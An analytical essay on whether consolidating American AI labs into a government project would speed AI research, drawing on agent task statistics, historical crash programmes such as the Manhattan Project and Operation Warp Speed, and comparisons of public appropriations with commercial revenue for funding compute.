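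Agents now complete a larger share of this work without help. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), an article on OpenAI's November report. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, so the increases do not measure improvement in the agents alone.

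Agents have taken over much less of the decision-making about what to do. High-level planning was a minimal share of their output in the September report, and OpenAI said people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Extra staff would therefore be most useful if they were good at those decisions.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If the two losses would hurt equally, a small percentage change in compute matters about 1.4 times as much as the same percentage change in staff. With λ = 0.5, quadrupling only the staff would then speed up research by about a third, while quadrupling only the compute would speed it up by half. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that compute already matters more than headcount.

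Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* shows how the remaining human work can limit the gain from AI. In Jones's model, the gain depends on the share of tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how much the other tasks hold up progress. If AI instantly did half the work on a project and people took as long as before over the other half, the project would at most double in speed.

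More agents would not necessarily remove this limit. *Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR that compares agents to robots picking apples. The robots clear the fruit up to a certain height, and adding more robots does not let them reach any higher. A merged project could use its extra chips to run more agents, but it would still need better agents, or people with good judgement, to make the harder discoveries.

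The agents also have to avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the tools for dividing up and recombining research limit how many researchers a project can use at once. If a leading company already had as many agents as its tools could coordinate, quadrupling their number would add nothing until the tools improved. The gain from a merger would then be smaller than a constant λ implies.

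AI agents avoid many of the costs that Brooks described. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment records. But copies of one model also share its blind spots. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

### The staff worth merging

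The most valuable recruits would be the people who choose experiments well. Suppose five labs each have 200 researchers, and the best 40 in each lab choose its experiments. If research taste follows the same bell curve in every lab, each group of 40 averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. The best 40 of all 1,000 researchers would average 2.15. If an extra standard deviation of taste makes experiments 1.5 times as valuable, having those 40 choose for all five labs would make the average experiment about 36% more valuable.

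The managers would have to find the right 40 people. If the managers' ratings had a correlation of only 0.5 with researchers' taste, the gain would be about 17%. The chosen researchers would also have roughly five times as many experiments to oversee. If the project needed 200 people to oversee them, the group's average taste would fall back to 1.40 and the merger would not improve it. Agents make the smaller group more realistic because they can take over the monitoring and coding that would otherwise fill its time.

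Researchers who know about unpublished results could also save the project time, for example by warning that a promising idea had already failed in a large training run. They could pass on much of what they know in the first months, so this benefit might not last long. Engineers who run each lab's chips would be useful for longer, because the project would inherit several kinds of hardware and AI agents are still poor at writing some of the code for them. The findings on co-authors suggest moving these people together with their closest collaborators.

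Most other staff would add much less than the top researchers. A project that followed Aschenbrenner's plan to move a few hundred researchers to a secure site might therefore lose little speed by leaving the rest behind, provided it chose the right people and took the chips as well.

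## What wartime and crash research programmes show

Google and Meta concentrated researchers whom they already employed or could afford to hire. Governments have concentrated researchers much further in crash programmes, and supporters of a national AGI project usually cite the most famous one, the Manhattan Project. Such programmes are hard to learn from because they changed several things at once, bringing scientists together while also giving them a deadline and far more money than before.

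A useful comparison between these programmes and an AI merger has to separate the work each programme put under one management from the work it only paid for. It also has to consider whether scientists already understood how to reach the goal, and how soon they would have reached it without the programme.

### The Manhattan Project

Physicists knew much of the science before the US Army took charge. Two chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, but little happened in the United States for more than two years, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling 2010). The government's first outlay was $6,000 in February 1940. In May 1941 a scientific committee estimated that a bomb would take until at least 1945 but could not say how much longer.

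Two months later, American officials received a draft British report with a much more definite plan. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, could cause an enormous explosion, and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Gosling considers this the turning point for the American effort. The two countries' programmes were still separate, so the gain came from sharing knowledge rather than merging them.

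Britain could not afford a full bomb programme while fighting for survival, so it later reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent scientists to every Manhattan Project facility. This was the closest the project came to absorbing a competitor. Its American scientists came mostly from universities, which were not trying to build rival bombs.

Most of the remaining work was producing enough material. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. In 1940, a single magnetic separator would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram. The other possible bomb material, plutonium, forms inside a nuclear reactor. In *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, a study of American wartime research, Gross and Sampat (2020) note that the first experimental reactor would have taken 70,000 years to make enough for a bomb. The project needed better machines, but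 it also needed many more of them. A thousand separators produce a thousand times as much as one, so λ was close to 1 for this part of the work.

In May 1942 the scientists in charge were considering four methods. Three separated uranium, using magnets, centrifuges or gaseous diffusion (forcing it as a gas through a porous barrier), and the fourth made plutonium in a reactor. None was clearly ahead, so they recommended pursuing them all. Gross and Sampat count five methods because they treat two reactor designs separately.

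Expert opinion then changed from month to month. The committee in charge briefly considered relying on the magnets alone. In November it dropped the centrifuge, which had received much of the early money, and ranked gaseous diffusion behind the magnets and the reactor. Within weeks a review committee ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that the magnets would ever produce a useful amount. The Army built all three kinds of plant.

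A project that backed only the experts' favourite method would probably have been slower. The British report had recommended gaseous diffusion alone, but magnetic separators did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. The centrifuge needed more time, but it later became the standard way to enrich uranium.

A fifth method, liquid thermal diffusion, survived because it had a different sponsor. The government's uranium committee had dismissed it in 1940, but the physicist Philip Abelson kept working on it for the Navy. In 1944 the Army used his work to build another plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, the three uranium plants there each used a different method and were designed to run at the same time. Abelson's method probably sped up the bomb's completion by only about a week, but it shows that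 even a well-funded project pursuing several approaches can miss a useful one.

Single management did allow the project to take unusual risks. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building plutonium facilities on 1 December 1942, a day before the first self-sustaining chain reaction. He also skipped pilot plants, which saved time but caused repeated shutdowns later. When scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory found in 1944 that their plutonium would not work in the planned bomb design, the laboratory reorganised within weeks around a different one, which it tested successfully in July 1945.

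Spending rose so much that it is impossible to say how much of this speed came from pooling. Before the Army took over the last of the research in May 1943, the government's wartime research office had signed fission contracts worth $19 million. The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion, over a hundred times as much. With λ = 0.5, multiplying research input by 100 makes research ten times as fast, whereas merging the five American AI labs (k = 3.4) makes it 1.8 times as fast. The comparison is crude because most of the $2.2 billion went on factories and towns, but it suggests that we should not expect an AI merger to have an effect on the same scale.

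Other countries' bomb programmes give only a rough idea of how fast the work would have gone without a consolidated project. Germany was little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, with the help of stolen American designs. Both countries had fewer resources to spare, so their slower progress does not show how much putting the American work under a single management helped.

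### Contracts instead of a merger

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) ran the early fission research but handled most of its other work very differently. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat point out that people who want to copy the wartime effort often cite the Manhattan Project instead of OSRD, which managed dozens of programmes.

The US Office of Scientific Research and Development began in June 1940 as a committee of eight and grew to 1,500 people. It spent $536 million through more than 2,500 contracts. Most scientists stayed at their universities and companies. The office could review a proposal within a week, and contractors often started work long before signing a contract. When several companies refused to give up control of their inventions, the office let most industrial contractors keep their patents in return for a free licence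 for military use.

The office pooled people when it needed a complete new system. For radar, it created a laboratory at MIT that grew from about 20 scientists to more than 4,000 staff. For medicine and chemistry, where problems were easier to divide, it spread contracts widely. AI is more like radar, because a frontier model is one large system. But even the radar laboratory left most manufacturing to companies, and the office moved work on jamming enemy radar to a separate laboratory at Harvard. The MIT laboratory also depended on outside knowledge, because British scientists had brought over the cavity magnetron, which made compact, powerful radar possible.

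Penicillin shows how much separate companies can achieve when they share information. Officials backed two ways of making the drug. Nine companies, two universities and a government department tried to synthesise it, which senior officials expected to be cheaper and easier than growing it in mould. Others worked on the mould method. The synthetic programme produced no usable drug during the war, while monthly output of natural penicillin rose about 1,500-fold, from 425 million units in June 1943 to nearly 650 billion two years later.

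The government passed technical results between the companies, found them equipment and protected them from antitrust action. Private companies paid for nearly three quarters of the new plants. Without the government's help, production would probably have grown more slowly, since some companies were reluctant to take part. Having two approaches also had a drawback, because companies reportedly hesitated to build plants that a synthetic drug might make obsolete.

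The malaria programme was much less successful at finding something new. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people, but their best discovery, chloroquine, came too late for the war. The Army instead relied on atabrine, an existing German drug, after tests showed it was safe and effective. The search was easy to run in parallel, but this did not guarantee a new drug in time.

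Gross and Sampat have also measured the effects of the medical programme. NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025), a summary of their study, puts the programme's cost at about $400 million in today's money. In subjects with little research before the war, publications had nearly doubled from their 1930 level by the early 1950s. In established subjects, the increase peaked at about 40% in 1946 and then shrank. During the 1950s, the types of drug the programme focused on yielded one or two more new drugs a year than other types.

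These are large effects for a small programme, but they came mostly after the emergency. Gross and Sampat describe the results during the war itself as mixed in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*. The programme worked through 590 separate contracts, so its results show the effect of directing money and attention to neglected subjects, not of merging laboratories. The study does report that about as many American servicemen died of disease as of combat injuries in the First World War, while in the Second about 7 died of disease for every 100 who died of combat injuries, a fall that medical research only partly explains.

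### Two genome projects

The race to read the human genome is a closer parallel to the choice between one AI project and several. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and was scheduled to finish in 2005. Its laboratories, spread across six countries, shared their data but kept their own managers and funders. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter helped found a private competitor, Celera, which promised to finish within three years for a tenth of the public project's planned $3 billion.

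The public project's leaders responded within months by bringing the finishing date forward to 2003 and deciding to produce a rough draft first. The Wellcome Trust, the main British funder, increased its support. Both sides announced drafts in June 2000, and the public project completed its version in April 2003.

Competition therefore seems to have cut the remaining time from seven years to five. But both sides also got much faster sequencing machines at about the same time, so the public project might have beaten its old schedule anyway. Celera's speed is also hard to judge, because it combined its own data with data the public laboratories posted online daily.

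Talks between Celera and the public Human Genome Project about working together broke down over access to data. A merger would have avoided sequencing the same genome twice, but it would also have removed the pressure that made the public project hurry. Even if competition produced the genome sooner, Celera's restrictions on the use of its data slowed some of the work that followed. The economist Heidi Williams later found that they reduced research and product development on the affected genes by 20–30%.

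### Apollo and Operation Warp Speed

The Apollo programme had a clear goal and put Americans on the Moon in July 1969, eight years after President Kennedy proposed it. NASA made the main decisions, and private contractors did most of the work. Engineers already understood the basic physics, and early rockets had reached orbit. Nobody else in the United States was trying to land people on the Moon, so Apollo created an effort that might not otherwise have existed for decades, rather than speeding up an existing commercial race.

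The economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied Apollo's economic effects, using American responses to Soviet space technology to separate the effects of extra research spending from ordinary local growth. They found that the spending raised output, employment and investment in space-related manufacturing, but by about as much as other government spending would have. This is evidence that Apollo did not give the economy an unusually large boost, but it does not show whether centralizing so many decisions in NASA helped the agency reach the Moon faster.

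Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, left the developers as separate companies. In 2020 the government backed six vaccines from these rivals, two for each of three technologies. It paid for large trials or ordered doses in advance, and it helped companies start manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Regulators authorised the first vaccine in December, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years.

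Earlier research on related viruses and on messenger RNA had solved many of the scientific problems. Pfizer finished first and took no government money for development, although it had a large advance order. Its vaccine might therefore have arrived about as soon without the programme, but with fewer doses ready. Two of the six never received American authorisation, so a government that had chosen one company early could easily have chosen badly. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) treats the choice between concentrating money and spreading it as one of the main tradeoffs in a crisis.

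### Slow and failed projects

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, shows how joint management can delay a project. Its seven members, including China, Russia, the United States and the European Union, signed an agreement in 2006 and expected to start the reactor in 2016. The schedule published in 2024 put the start of research in 2034. Members contribute parts as well as money, so that their own industries gain experience. Engineers have to fit together components from different countries, and some early sections of the reactor vessel needed lengthy repairs. Fusion on this scale would be difficult for a single country too, so joint management explains only part of the delay.

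CERN has been much more successful, but speed was never its main purpose. Levin and Maas (2020) write in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that its Large Hadron Collider took about ten years to build and cost about $475 million a year. The members shared the collider but kept some competition among the scientists. Two teams, each with its own detector, searched for the Higgs boson and announced matching results in 2012. A shared computing centre for AI could work similarly, with rival research teams using the same chips.

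Japan's Fifth Generation computer project pooled researchers to work on AI itself. From 1982, the trade ministry brought engineers from competing electronics companies into one institute, with about $400 million over the following decade, to build parallel computers that reasoned with formal logic. The engineers built working machines, but ordinary chips improved so quickly that the specialised hardware had little commercial appeal. The project had also concentrated Japan's effort on logic programming, which did not lead to human-like intelligence.

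The United States made a similar mistake without merging its laboratories. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative from 1983 to 1993. Levin and Maas say the goal was what people would now call AGI, and conclude that DARPA wrongly thought it knew enough to build it.

### Did merging make the difference?

The last column of this table is a rough judgement, because nobody can rerun these programmes without the government's involvement.

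| Programme | What it put under one management | Was the science ready? | Likely pace without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Research, plants and bomb design | Mostly | Years slower |
| Wartime radar | Most American microwave research | Mostly | Slower, though Britain already had key technology |
| Penicillin | Little; companies shared results | Yes for growing it, no for synthesis | Slower mass production |
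| Human Genome Project | Data, but not laboratories | Yes | Celera might still have produced a draft |
| Apollo | Main design decisions | Mostly | Perhaps no landing for decades |
| Operation Warp Speed | Funding and logistics | Mostly | First vaccine perhaps as soon, but fewer doses |
| Large Hadron Collider | The accelerator | Yes | Probably no equivalent European machine |
| ITER | The reactor, with parts from each member | Partly | Unclear |
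| Fifth Generation | Researchers and one technical approach | No | Little different |

Some consolidated programmes were fast and others were slow. The Manhattan Project was fast under strong central control, while ITER was slow under a shared organisation. Warp Speed was fast with competing companies. The successful crash programmes were more alike in having plenty of money, an urgent goal, and scientists who understood most of what they had to do. Several also paid for more than one approach.

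Nine cases are too few to support a firm rule, and they are not a random sample. People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they worked. Levin and Maas imagine governments attempting ten crash programmes for AGI, nine premature and one successful. If historians later wrote only about the success, such programmes would seem to work every time rather than one time in ten. Governments also tend to start crash programmes when experts say a goal is within reach, so some of these successes might have come fairly soon anyway.

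Much of the wartime evidence also comes from people who ran the programmes and had reason to think well of them, a problem Gross and Sampat acknowledge. The United States had advantages that might not recur. Its scientific community was small enough for a few leaders to know whom to recruit, and by October 1941 the research office had involved 78% of the country's leading physicists. Scientists with friends and relatives in the armed forces had a strong reason to cooperate, which employees of five rival AI companies might not have in a forced merger.

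### When a goal is ready for a crash programme

Levin and Maas offer a way to tell beforehand whether a crash programme is likely to work. They compare the last stage of research to a runway. A field reaches the runway when scientists have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and can divide the remaining work into engineering problems. More money can then speed up the research, because many teams can work at once.

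Money achieves much less before the basic science is known. Levin and Maas argue that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably not had a bomb by 1935. Nobody had discovered fission yet, so officials would not have known what to build.

They suggest six signs that AI has reached its runway:

- Researchers can list the problems that, once solved, would add up to AGI.
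- They can predict how much performance improves with more compute, data and training.
- Progress depends more on equipment that money can buy than on rare insights.
- Several approaches to each obstacle can go ahead at the same time.
- Experiments give results quickly.
- Well-informed companies and governments start behaving as if the goal is close.

In 2020, Levin and Maas thought AI had probably not reached this stage, because few leading researchers said they had a complete plan for AGI and no AI laboratory had an annual budget of even a few billion dollars. But they allowed that simply enlarging systems like GPT-3 might be enough to reach AGI, in which case the runway had already begun.

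### Does AI pass the test now?

AI now shows most of these signs, some more clearly than others. Companies' behaviour has changed the most. Anthropic alone now spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute. Companies also expect to earn money from products short of AGI, so their spending does not prove they know how to build AGI, but the argument from small budgets no longer applies.

Findings by Whitfill et al. and Mertens et al. suggest that compute matters a great deal and that researchers can predict fairly well what more of it will achieve. Small experiments are quick and easy to run in parallel, although frontier training runs are slow and the companies use similar methods.

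The list of remaining problems is the weakest part of the case. When an American committee recommended a major effort in November 1941, it thought a bomb would need between two and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, a 50-fold range. Davidson's two median estimates of the training compute that AGI needs differed by a factor of 100,000. A government might finish its planned training run and find that it was far too small, or that AGI needed something other than a larger run.

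Automating AI research is a narrower goal that comes closer to passing this test. Companies can measure how much AI research their agents do unaided, and OpenAI's figures rose quickly during 2026, though people still did nearly all the high-level planning. A crash programme could start without a complete plan for AGI, automate the research first, and then use the AI researchers to work out the remaining steps. It would depend on those researchers making any missing breakthroughs, and on progress not slowing as ideas became harder to find.

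Passing the test would still not make a merger as powerful as the Manhattan Project. Levin and Maas have in mind a programme with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which only the richest governments could afford. Even taking all American compute would probably give the leader only four to seven times its current research compute. A government would also have less to add than in 1942, when the field had been short of money, because the companies in 2026 are already moving very fast.

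Levin and Maas also describe a future with no runway, in which AGI depends on one unexpected discovery and then arrives suddenly. Extra chips would do little to hasten the discovery itself, which would strengthen the case for keeping several companies pursuing different ideas.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are misguiding policy. She examines three parts of the comparison that she thinks have received too little attention: who has command, what safety means, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project. She concludes that the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. The Manhattan Project comparison encourages haste, since its best-known lesson is that a country should race to finish first.

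Gibbons finds the comparison useful in one respect, which is that both technologies can give one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies can decide whether to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. But a nuclear weapon does its damage directly, while a released AI model does harm later, when people misuse it. Gibbons quotes two other writers who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to publicly releasing a powerful technology that its users can improve.

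The Army was the only customer for the atomic bomb. Gross and Sampat think the wartime approach works best when the government is the final buyer and controls how people use the result, and they are less confident about problems with many different users. AI companies have customers all over the world, whose payments help buy chips and whose complaints show where the models fail. A secret merged project that cut off those customers would lose that revenue and feedback.

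The Manhattan Project also had a clear test of success, the detonation of the first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the bomb did not then help scientists design better ones. AGI might have no such obvious test, and the systems built along the way would speed up later research. The Manhattan Project is therefore a better guide to the years before AI takes over research than to the takeoff afterwards.

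## Government appropriations compared with commercial revenue as the source of funds

American taxpayers paid for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, but customers, shareholders and lenders pay for most of today's AI. A merger of AI projects under state control could replace their money with government appropriations, which legislatures usually approve for one year at a time.

The source of the money affects how fast compute grows, and therefore how soon takeoff starts. It matters less once a short takeoff is under way, because the project then has to rely on the chips it already has.

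### How sales pay for more compute

A company that trains a better model can earn more from it, buy more chips, and use them to train an even better one. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls this the "compute feedback loop". It tracks the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. This run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

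Growth has since slowed. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than it had hoped (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $16.8 billion in the third, but Blodget calculated that it barely grew from July to September (2026, *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*). Its growth seems to have resumed, since its annualized revenue was $81 billion by late November (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Together, the two companies' annualized revenue was about $131 billion, a quarter more than in August.

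AI revenue still pays for only a small part of the new hardware. The generative AI market has almost $200 billion a year in revenue, while Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Technology companies' other businesses cover most of the difference, along with lenders and shareholders who expect AI to earn far more later. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, nearly five times its third-quarter revenue.

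The technology companies are running short of spare cash. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investments, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It was negative at three of the four in the third quarter.

Both *GATE* and Davidson's model in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* include a smoother version of this loop, in which part of the economy's output is reinvested in AI. In Davidson's model, investment accelerates when AI can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. Davidson considers it a significant weakness that the model does not derive this investment from the profits companies expect. If AI companies captured little of the value they created, they might not be able to raise the money, and takeoff would be slower.

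Neither model distinguishes customers' money from taxpayers' money. The planner in *GATE* can direct any share of the world's output to AI, much as a government with unlimited power to tax could. Investment tends to be lower under an optional setting that makes the planner unsure how much compute is needed for automation, and a legislature would be at least as unsure.

A legislature that appropriated the same amount every year would break the loop. Computing power per dollar rises by about 30% a year, so a flat budget would buy 1.3 times as much compute each year as the year before. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, which buys 2.2 times as much compute as the year before.

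### Private spending has overtaken Apollo

Berg and Ho converted the peak budgets of the two best-known American crash programmes into 2025 dollars by taking the same share of 2025 GDP. The other percentages in this table, except Epoch AI's 3%, use the same GDP figure of about $30.5 trillion.

| Spending | Billion dollars a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 122 | 0.4% |
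| All federal research and development | 200 | 0.7% |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | 244 | 0.8% |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | 720–740 | 2.4% |
| All AI capital spending, 2026 | approaching 1,000 | about 3% |

In 2022 an Apollo-sized budget would have been much larger than the total capital spending of the five largest builders of AI infrastructure, which was $155 billion. By 2024 the four companies in the table were spending about $250 billion, roughly the Apollo figure. Their 2026 spending is nearly three times that, as Chang (2026) also reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Some of this money pays for things other than AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter, and much of the rest goes to its retail business.

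A government could still outspend any single AI lab. $244 billion would be nearly five times the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. But the government would be bidding for chips that other buyers already want.

*GATE* includes a penalty for expanding too quickly. Let x be the compute added in a year, as a multiple of the existing stock. Each unit then costs

((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·x)

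times as much as it would in a very slow expansion. The constant χ sets how steeply costs rise, and *GATE* uses values above 2. The other constant, a, sets how soon they start to rise.

With illustrative values of a = 1 and χ = 3, each unit of compute costs 4.3 times the slow-expansion price if the world adds twice its existing stock in a year. An Apollo-sized budget on top of $1 trillion of private spending would raise total spending by about a quarter but buy only 11% more new compute. To gain much more, the government would have to take over chips that other buyers had ordered, as it would through a merger or a system of priority orders.

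Replacing private spending altogether would be much harder than adding to it. The United States would have to spend about 3% of GDP on AI, roughly what it spends on defence. Congress has refused a far smaller sum, $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office.

The cost would also keep rising. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading labs use most of the world's AI compute, increasing that compute fourfold a year would require capital spending to more than double annually. Three doublings from 3% of GDP would reach 24%, a level of effort the United States has made only in a world war. Private investors could not sustain that either, unless AI had already begun to make the economy grow much faster.

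### What happens if the project stops selling

If the government merged the American labs into a secret project, the project might withdraw its models from the market. It would then lose about $131 billion a year in revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic alone, slightly more than a budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project would provide.

The project would also lose the investors who cover OpenAI's losses. Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, or $54 billion a year at that rate. If Anthropic roughly breaks even, Congress would have to appropriate $185 billion a year to maintain the two companies' present spending, less whatever the project saved on marketing and customer support. An Apollo-sized budget would leave $59 billion for anything new. If the companies' revenue would otherwise have doubled in a year, the increase would have offset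 that margin in just over six months.

The government would also inherit the companies' contracts. Parekh puts Anthropic's compute commitments at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion, which together equal nearly seven years of Apollo-level spending. The government could cancel some of the contracts, but the companies building the data centres might then stop work.

In exchange, the project could use for research the chips that now serve customers. Suppose it starts with 100 units of compute, half of them serving customers, and that its stock tripled over the previous year, so it had just bought 67 units. It stops selling, and Congress then funds chip purchases at the same level every year. With chips improving 30% a year, it buys 87 units in the first year and 113 in the second. Ignoring chips that wear out, the two choices compare like this:

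| | Research compute if it stops selling | Research compute if it keeps selling and its stock still triples |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 50 |
| After one year | 187 | 150 |
| After two years | 300 | 450 |

Ending commercial sales would therefore help a project that expected to finish takeoff within about a year, and hurt one that needed longer. If commercial growth were slower, so that the stock only doubled each year with continued sales, the project that stopped selling would stay ahead for more than three years.

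These figures leave out what a developer learns from customers about its models' faults. They also depend on Congress replacing the lost revenue immediately. A gap of several months between the last sale and the first appropriation could leave the project unable to pay for electricity or new chips.

### Building before the revenue arrives

A state can build a much larger AI system before there are customers for it. Private investors often wait for customers because the returns are uncertain and they could lose an enormous amount of money. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

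In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI argues that investors will therefore scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and look at the returns before paying for the next step. A lead time is the delay between planning a new model and releasing it. Larger projects have longer ones, because they need things that nobody can rent or buy at short notice:

| What the developer has to do | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
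|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About six months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would push this back to about 2035. The delay is about five years, even though a trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases from $15 billion, because investors have to wait longer for evidence at every stage and these delays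 add up.

A state could run some of these stages at the same time. Suppose an investor waits two to three years to see whether a very large data centre succeeds before ordering chips that require a new factory. The chips would arrive six to eight years after work on the data centre began. A government that started the data centre and the factory together would have the chips in four to five years.

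So far, companies have been bolder than this argument suggests and are already building ahead of their revenue. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 was triple its 2025 spending, well above the earlier 2.2-fold trend. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, almost four years of Apollo-level spending.

Some delays also come from suppliers rather than cautious investors. Microsoft cut its expected 2026 capital spending by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Epoch AI suggests that an "AI Manhattan Project" could shorten lead times with massive spending up front, but acknowledges that there is little evidence on how much time extra money would save. Its example of unusually fast construction is the first stage of the Colossus data centre, which xAI, a private company, built in 122 days.

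The state's advantage is therefore probably greatest in chip factories and power plants, which take the longest to build and could stand idle if demand fell short. The state would have to start funding them years before takeoff for this advantage to matter.

### Carrying on through a crash

A government can also keep paying when investors lose confidence. In October 2026, AI shares fell after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Cloud companies that had borrowed heavily to buy chips, such as CoreWeave, were especially exposed because interest rates were also rising. OpenAI struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target.

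At the end of October, the richest companies, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, still expected to spend almost as much in 2026 as they had forecast in July, and more in 2027. Anthropic's record share sale came a few weeks later. The autumn decline therefore made money scarcer for weaker companies but did not stop the build-out.

A deeper crash would make public money much more important. If private AI spending fell from $1 trillion to $500 billion, an Apollo-sized budget would replace about half the loss. It would also buy more chips per dollar, because the government would face fewer competing buyers. A crash would reduce tax revenue, but the US government can usually borrow when companies can't.

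In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders proposed that the government nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them. They doubt that selling frontier models will ever be reliably profitable. Training is expensive, a newer model replaces each one within months, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only slightly worse. They think companies can fail under these conditions even though millions of people find their products useful.

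The proposal would split each company in two. Public research centres similar to the national laboratories would develop the models under congressional oversight. The data centres would become utilities, like water or electricity companies, with local or regional owners and regulated fees.

Waiting for a crash would make nationalisation cheaper. Anthropic's share sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and Parekh puts OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. Buying both at those prices would cost as much as eleven years of Apollo-level spending, and the government would still have to pay for research.

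But takeoff would probably be slower after this rescue than with a healthy private industry. Schneier and Sanders want to bring researchers' pay into line with civil service salaries and let those who object leave. They would also limit training according to its cost and public benefit, instead of paying for rival companies' ever-larger training runs. They regard AGI as fanciful, so they are not proposing a crash programme to reach it.

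The effect of public funding would also depend on the reason for the crash. If investors left because AI had stopped improving, public money would support a stalled field, and takeoff would probably be far away with or without it. If they left because competition had driven prices down while AI kept improving, the government could sustain fast progress that the market no longer paid for.

Even talk of nationalisation could deter investors, because shareholders who expect the government to take over a company at a low price have less reason to finance its next data centre. A government that hinted at a takeover for two years before acting might have to replace private money sooner than it planned.

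### The risk of an annual vote

Government funding can also disappear, though for different reasons than commercial revenue. The Superconducting Super Collider, an American particle accelerator planned for an 87-kilometre ring under Texas, lost its funding after President Reagan approved it in 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimate had passed $10 billion, the Cold War was over, and most of the hoped-for foreign contributions had not arrived.

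The House of Representatives voted to stop the collider in 1992, and the Senate saved it. The House voted against it again in 1993, and that October Congress cancelled it. The government had already spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

An AGI project would have some protection that the collider lacked. It would have military uses and a foreign rival, and if Congress cancelled it, the government could rent or sell its chips to companies more easily than it could sell a half-dug tunnel. At the 30% annual depreciation that *GATE* cites, however, the chips would lose half their value in two years.

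The risk of losing funding also grows with the number of votes a project must win. If a project has a 90% chance of winning each annual vote, it has a 59% chance of winning five in a row. A project expected to reach takeoff within a year might need to win only one. A new chip factory takes four or five years to build, so the investments that benefit most from a government's patience are also the most at risk of being cut by a later Congress.

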